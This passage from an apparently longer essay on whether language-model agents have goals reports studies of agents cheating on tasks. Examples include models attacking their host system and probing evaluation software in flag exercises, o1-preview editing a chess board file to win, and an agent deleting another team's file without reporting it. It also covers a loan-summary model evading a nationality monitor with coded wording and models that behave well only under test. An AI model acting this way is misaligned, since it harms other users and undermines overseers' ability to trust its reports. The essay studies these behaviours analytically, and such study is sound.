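Agents built on language models show a similar gap when they cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* averages each model's rate over 25 scenarios, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the lowest rates, 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and the highest, 50.9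 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache, a store of files that programmers reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

Presumably all these companies want agents that do the work properly, so their intentions cannot explain why the rates of cheating differ so much. One of Google's models cheated in most runs and another in about one run in twelve, and it is hard to believe that Google wanted that difference.

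The cause may differ from the one in CoinRun, where the reward was right but the levels were too similar. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn to cheat in training, when the reward depends on a check they can pass without doing the work. In that case the reward itself is at fault, as it would be if an agent could earn it by deleting failing tests.

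How often a model cheats depends on the tasks, so no single figure measures its tendency to cheat. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, 11 per cent, on CheatBench, a test by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. On Gray Swan's scenarios, the same model cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs.

Cheating also doesn't show that an agent has a secret goal. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five models cybersecurity exercises that involved finding a hidden string of characters, called a flag, inside a simulated computer system. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that each model cheated in between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent of its 475 runs, though nobody had prompted it to. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked the system that hosted them, and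 probed the evaluation software for answers. These tactics have little in common except that each might produce the flag, so by Bennett's standard the flag is a good candidate for what the models were after. But their instructions also told them to find the flag, so they may have had exactly the goal they were given and ignored the limits that came with it.

In an experiment TIME reported in February 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, tested whether language models would cheat when faced with a seemingly impossible task. It set them to play chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any of them. When OpenAI's o1-preview was losing, it wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file that recorded where the pieces were, which gave it a winning position. A traditional chess program could not do this,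 because it chooses only from a list of legal moves.

Asking an agent what it was after may not settle the question. When the AI Security Institute asked models about their behaviour, the models described it as wrong in fewer than half the cases. Even when they acknowledged what they had done, they often presented it as permitted. That could be an excuse or how they had understood the rules.

### Ability and effort

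Failure on an honest task is ambiguous too, because the model may lack the necessary ability or may have it and not use it. Everitt and colleagues try to separate the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure the relevant abilities in small tasks, then set a larger task that requires several of them at once and check whether the model does as well as its separate abilities would allow.

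As an example with invented figures, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from a limited number of blocks, and can measure the blocks only roughly. In one small task, it estimates the lengths well by measuring each block several times and taking the average. In another, it is given the exact lengths and picks the right blocks. If it did both of these things as well when building the tower, its towers would average 90 centimetres. Towers built from randomly chosen blocks would average 50, and the model's actual towers average 70. The model has achieved (70 − 50)/(90 − 50), or half, of the improvement over random choice that it was capable of.

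Everitt and colleagues found that most models were not fully goal-directed, meaning that they did not use all of their ability to pursue a goal, and that they fell short especially in gathering information. This measure is useful because it separates how capable a model is from how much of its ability it uses. A small model that uses all of its ability can score higher than a large one that builds a taller tower with half of its ability.

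But using two abilities together may itself be an ability. A pupil who can spell every word in a dictation may misspell some of them in an essay, even though he wants to spell them correctly, because he is also thinking about his argument. A model that measures each block five times in one test and only once while building a tower may likewise have lost track of what it needed to do. One could check by reminding it, halfway through, that its measurements are rough. If it then measures again, it probably had the goal all along.

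### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines tests of a model's behaviour with an examination of its internal workings. The model was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small one whose weights OpenAI has published. It received a text version of a square grid showing walls, its own position and a goal square, and chose one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares across and ranged from open ground to mazes.

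Every move the agent made on open ground was the best one available, but only 66.6 per cent of its moves in mazes were. It also did worse on larger grids, where 78.7 per cent of its moves were the best available, compared with 97.3 per cent on the smallest. These errors are weak evidence about whether it was trying to reach the goal, since a person trying to leave a maze also takes wrong turns.

The researchers then changed the grids without making them harder, by rotating them, reflecting them, flipping them along the diagonal, or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. This is good evidence that the model wasn't relying on the kind of habit that might explain the CoinRun program's behaviour, because an agent that simply tended to move right would have done badly once the grid was rotated.

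Other grids contained a key. In some, the key opened a door that blocked the way to the goal, and in others it was useless.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| The key opens a door that blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| There is no door, so the key is useless | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short paths, one with a useless key | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths without a key | 75.5% | – |

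The first row shows that the model could take an intermediate step for the sake of a later one. More surprisingly, the second row shows that the model fetched the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and that 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned from its training text that keys lead to progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal did not fully suppress this association.

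If the model were drawn to keys as strongly as to the goal, it would presumably have picked up the useless key more often. It seems to be only weakly drawn to them, which matters most when picking one up adds no steps, as on the two equally short paths. But the model's instructions had explained what keys and doors were for, so it may have treated the key as potentially useful. A person who has played many video games might pick it up for the same reason, even if their only goal was to get out.

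### Looking for the goal inside the model

To find out how the model represented its surroundings, the researchers trained a second program to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, as others had done with Othello-GPT. The program identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. Its estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids. It was less reliable about walls, but its overall accuracy showed that the model's activity contained an approximate map of the grid.

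The reconstructed map may explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on this map. In those cases the model may have been heading for the goal's position on the map. However, there are only four possible moves, and on open ground two of them often lead towards the goal, so any inaccurate map would make some wrong moves look right by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed map. They fitted best when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal, but this counted more moves as right, so the fit was likely to improve anyway.

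The researchers also looked for plans. The model writes out some reasoning before each move. Another program could predict the next move 41.5 per cent of the time from the model's activity just before this reasoning, and 66.5 per cent of the time from its activity just afterwards. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The program could also predict all of the next five moves correctly from the activity before the reasoning in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. So that activity contained a faint trace of a plan several moves ahead.

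Freire and colleagues point out that being able to decode a map from a model's activity does not show that the map guides what the model does. To test whether it does, they copied in activity from a run in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's choice of moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the points where the model was reading the grid or about to answer. Changing a single layer at the points where they had found the map had no effect.

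In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, changing the planned rhyme changed the line of verse. This is much better evidence that a model represents a target and that this representation guides its behaviour. The map in GPT-OSS-20B may also guide behaviour, perhaps through copies spread over many layers, but the experiment did not show that it does.

### Do language models want anything?

Philosophers disagree about whether behaviour and representations of this kind amount to beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini review the main theories. According to one popular view, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Interpretationists, such as Dennett, ask whether attributing beliefs and desires to someone makes good sense of what they do. The character in Smallville who planned a Valentine's Day party does well by either standard.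 Representationalists also require an inner state with the right content and the right influence on behaviour. The best candidate in Smallville is the sentence about the party in the character's files. The surrounding program passes this sentence to the language model when the character makes plans.

The main exceptions are theories that connect desire with consciousness. On one such theory, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be happening. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a person could do something purely out of duty and take no pleasure in it. They conclude that nearly all the theories they consider allow agents like those in Smallville to have beliefs and desires.

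Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They think coding agents are striking evidence of goals, because these agents break a large task into parts, write a plan, follow it, and try something else when it fails. But they see several difficulties. The user supplies the goal, and each session starts without memory of earlier ones. An agent's behaviour also depends on its pre-training, its later training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, with no clear ranking among them, so its apparent goals may be a patchwork.

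The first difficulty is not serious if a thing's purpose can be its own wherever it came from, as the example of the sleeper's robot suggests. The second depends on how developers build the agent, and some now give their agents a lasting memory. The third seems more important, and the useless key is a small example of it. The model was asked to reach the goal, but something from its training led it towards the key.

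Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat. A slight change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They offer two possible replies. Each session may produce a separate agent with its own goal, such as winning at chess or writing a poem. Or the model may have the same goal in every session, such as pleasing the user, in which case it may be lying to some users when it contradicts itself.

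The first reply fits what we know about the agents better. An agent can pursue checkmate for forty moves in one session, even if it does something else entirely in the next. The second reply can explain almost any answer as an attempt to please somebody, so it needs a test it could fail. One such test is whether a coding agent that has found a serious fault reports it to a user who plainly hopes to hear that there is none.

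List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, goes further than either. He thinks we have good reasons to regard many AI systems as intentional agents, which act towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. He starts from Dennett's view that a system is an agent if we can predict it well by treating it as one. But List takes such success only as evidence of agency, in the way that a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

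People often object that these systems are only mechanisms. List replies that we can describe the same thing at different levels. A computer is a physical system with electricity flowing through it, but it also runs a word processor, and every software engineer needs the second description. Similarly, a description of a voter's neurons explains how her arm goes up, but not why she voted for one party rather than another.

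Freire and colleagues are unconvinced by arguments like this. They accept that we can describe AI systems as if they had goals, but hold that real intentionality needs independent support and does not follow from our choice of words. They are right about the words, but successful predictions can be evidence of goals, especially in situations that nobody had in mind when choosing the words. The rotated grids are a modest example. Someone who assumed that the model was trying to reach the goal would have predicted that turning the grid would make no difference, and the researchers detected none.

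List also requires that an agent's beliefs and goals make a difference to what it does. A committee member would not raise her arm if she didn't intend to vote yes, and she would still raise it if she had the same intention in slightly different circumstances. The map in GPT-OSS-20B has not yet met this standard. Anyone can check this for the party planner by deleting the sentence about the party and seeing whether the invitations stop.

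### Goals without meanings

The strongest denial comes from an argument about language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. A speaker's words mean something on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions.
2. Language models cannot have these intentions.
3. So what language models produce has no meaning.

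In support of the first premise, they consider a woman who says that a bat is stuck in the window. Whether she is talking about an animal or sports equipment depends on which she meant. If she thinks it is the animal and is wrong, what she said is false, even if everyone around her can see a cricket bat and assumes she means that.

To support the second premise, they point out that a language model first cuts text into pieces, which are not always words, and converts each piece into a list of numbers. "Bat" becomes the same numbers whichever kind of bat is meant. They add that developers train these models from start to finish to predict the next piece of text. They conclude that if a model has any intentions, it intends only to make such predictions.

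The point about numbers holds only for the first step. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that each layer of the network then updates a word's numbers based on the words before it. By the later layers, "bat" can have quite different numbers after a sentence about cricket than after one about caves.

The point about training holds only if a system's intention must match what its developers trained it to do. CoinRun is a counterexample, because the researchers trained the program to get the coin but it learned to run to the end of the level. The description of the training is also incomplete, because developers reward agents for results as well, such as a repair that works.

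Suppose a user tells a shopping agent that her daughter has joined a cricket team and needs a bat. The agent looks at sports shops, finds the first one sold out, tries another and asks about the girl's height. Hattiangadi and Schoubye might still say that the word "bat" means nothing when the agent writes it. But we can predict that a cricket bat will arrive and not the animal, and the explanation is that the agent was trying to buy a cricket bat. A dog can want its dinner without meaning anything by words, so even if the argument about meaning is sound, it does not show that language model agents have no goals.

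### When both the belief and the goal are unknown

We may also be unable to tell from the evidence which goals these systems have. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise this problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, where they consider whether researchers could build a device that detects when a model is deliberately deceiving someone. Testing such a device requires examples of models that are certainly doing so, and they argue that we don't yet have the examples we need.

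They illustrate the difficulty with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door, without any thought of what the owner believes. If it keeps whining the same way when the owner is obviously sceptical, the second explanation is more likely.

They raise the same question about a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and made the decision. The training data favoured applicants of certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have been hiding its reasons, or it may have acquired a reflex that attached harsher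 words to some countries. Researchers could test this by telling the model that the monitor was off. If it had been hiding its reasons, it might then mention nationality openly, whereas a reflex would continue as before.

An agent's action depends on both its beliefs and its goals, so if we know neither, several combinations could explain it. The agent that deleted the 9,100-megabyte file may have wanted to free up space without harming anyone, and believed that nobody was using the file. Or it may have known that another team was using the file, and cared only about finishing the task. If we repeat the task with a clear notice that the file is in use, and the agent leaves it alone, that supports the first explanation.

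This will not always work, because the notice may not change what the agent believes. Smith and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which a prompt meant to make a model lie seems to have changed its beliefs, so that it was honestly saying something false. They think identifying a model's beliefs and goals is difficult at best, and that for current language models there may sometimes be no definite answer.

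Much the same is true of animals, as Bennett's monkey shows, and researchers who study them make progress by varying the circumstances. This can be done far more thoroughly with language models, because researchers can start the same agent a thousand times from the same state and change a single sentence. But a capable enough model might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasted, which is mostly not a problem with monkeys. The model's behaviour in the test would then fit a good goal and a bad one equally well, which is one reason researchers want to look inside the model.

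### Which thing has the goal?

We have used "the model" and "the agent" without specifying which thing might have the goal. There are at least three candidates: the trained network, the character it plays, and the whole agent, including its instructions, memory and tools.

List attributes free will to the whole system and not to the computer running the program, just as he attributes it to a person and not to the person's brain. This fits Smallville well, where one language model produced the behaviour of all 25 characters. If the goals belonged to the model, then whenever two characters wanted the same job, the model would want each of them to get it and the other not to. It is simpler to say that each character, with its own files, had its own goal.

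But the network also affects the agent's behaviour. One way to find out how much is to change one part of the agent and keep the rest. If we keep the network and change the request, the agent repairs a program instead of buying a bat, so the particular task comes from the request. When Gray Swan kept the tasks and changed the network, the rate of cheating ranged from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent, so a tendency to take forbidden short cuts comes largely from the network. According to IT Brew, telling an agent to do its own work also sometimes reduces cheating.

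It therefore seems best to attribute a particular goal, such as repairing this program, to the whole agent, and a standing tendency, such as cheating or being drawn to keys, to the network. A standing tendency could also be a goal if the network pursued the same result by different means under very different instructions. The cheating results don't show that it did, because in each scenario the agent may just have been pursuing the task it was given.

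If the goal belongs to the whole agent, developers can change how persistently the agent pursues it without retraining the network. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, argue that memory, planning and access to tools determine how far a system behaves as if it had intentions. They propose scoring a system from 0 to 4 on each of five features, such as foresight and how well it keeps to a plan after an interruption, and averaging the scores. They have not yet tried this on real systems. An average may also hide what matters most, since an agent that plans far ahead but drops its plans when interrupted could score the same as one that plans badly and never gives up.

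The character is the hardest candidate to assess. Freire and colleagues favour a suggestion by Murray Shanahan and others to understand a language model's conversation as role-play. On this view, a model that writes "I want to help you" is producing what a helpful assistant would say, not expressing a wish of its own. Smith and colleagues find it unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character intends to deceive anyone or is only following an instruction to write fiction.

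An actor playing Macbeth does not want the king dead. If he noticed that someone had swapped his stage dagger for a real one, he would stop, because he has aims of his own outside the play. We could test a language model for such aims by having it play a ruthless character and then making it clear that the harm was real. If it dropped the part in many different stories, that would be some evidence of an aim that did not belong to the character. The test is harder to run on a model than on an actor, because a file in a story and a file on a real disk may reach the model as the same text. The model could therefore keep playing the part after someone had connected it to real files.
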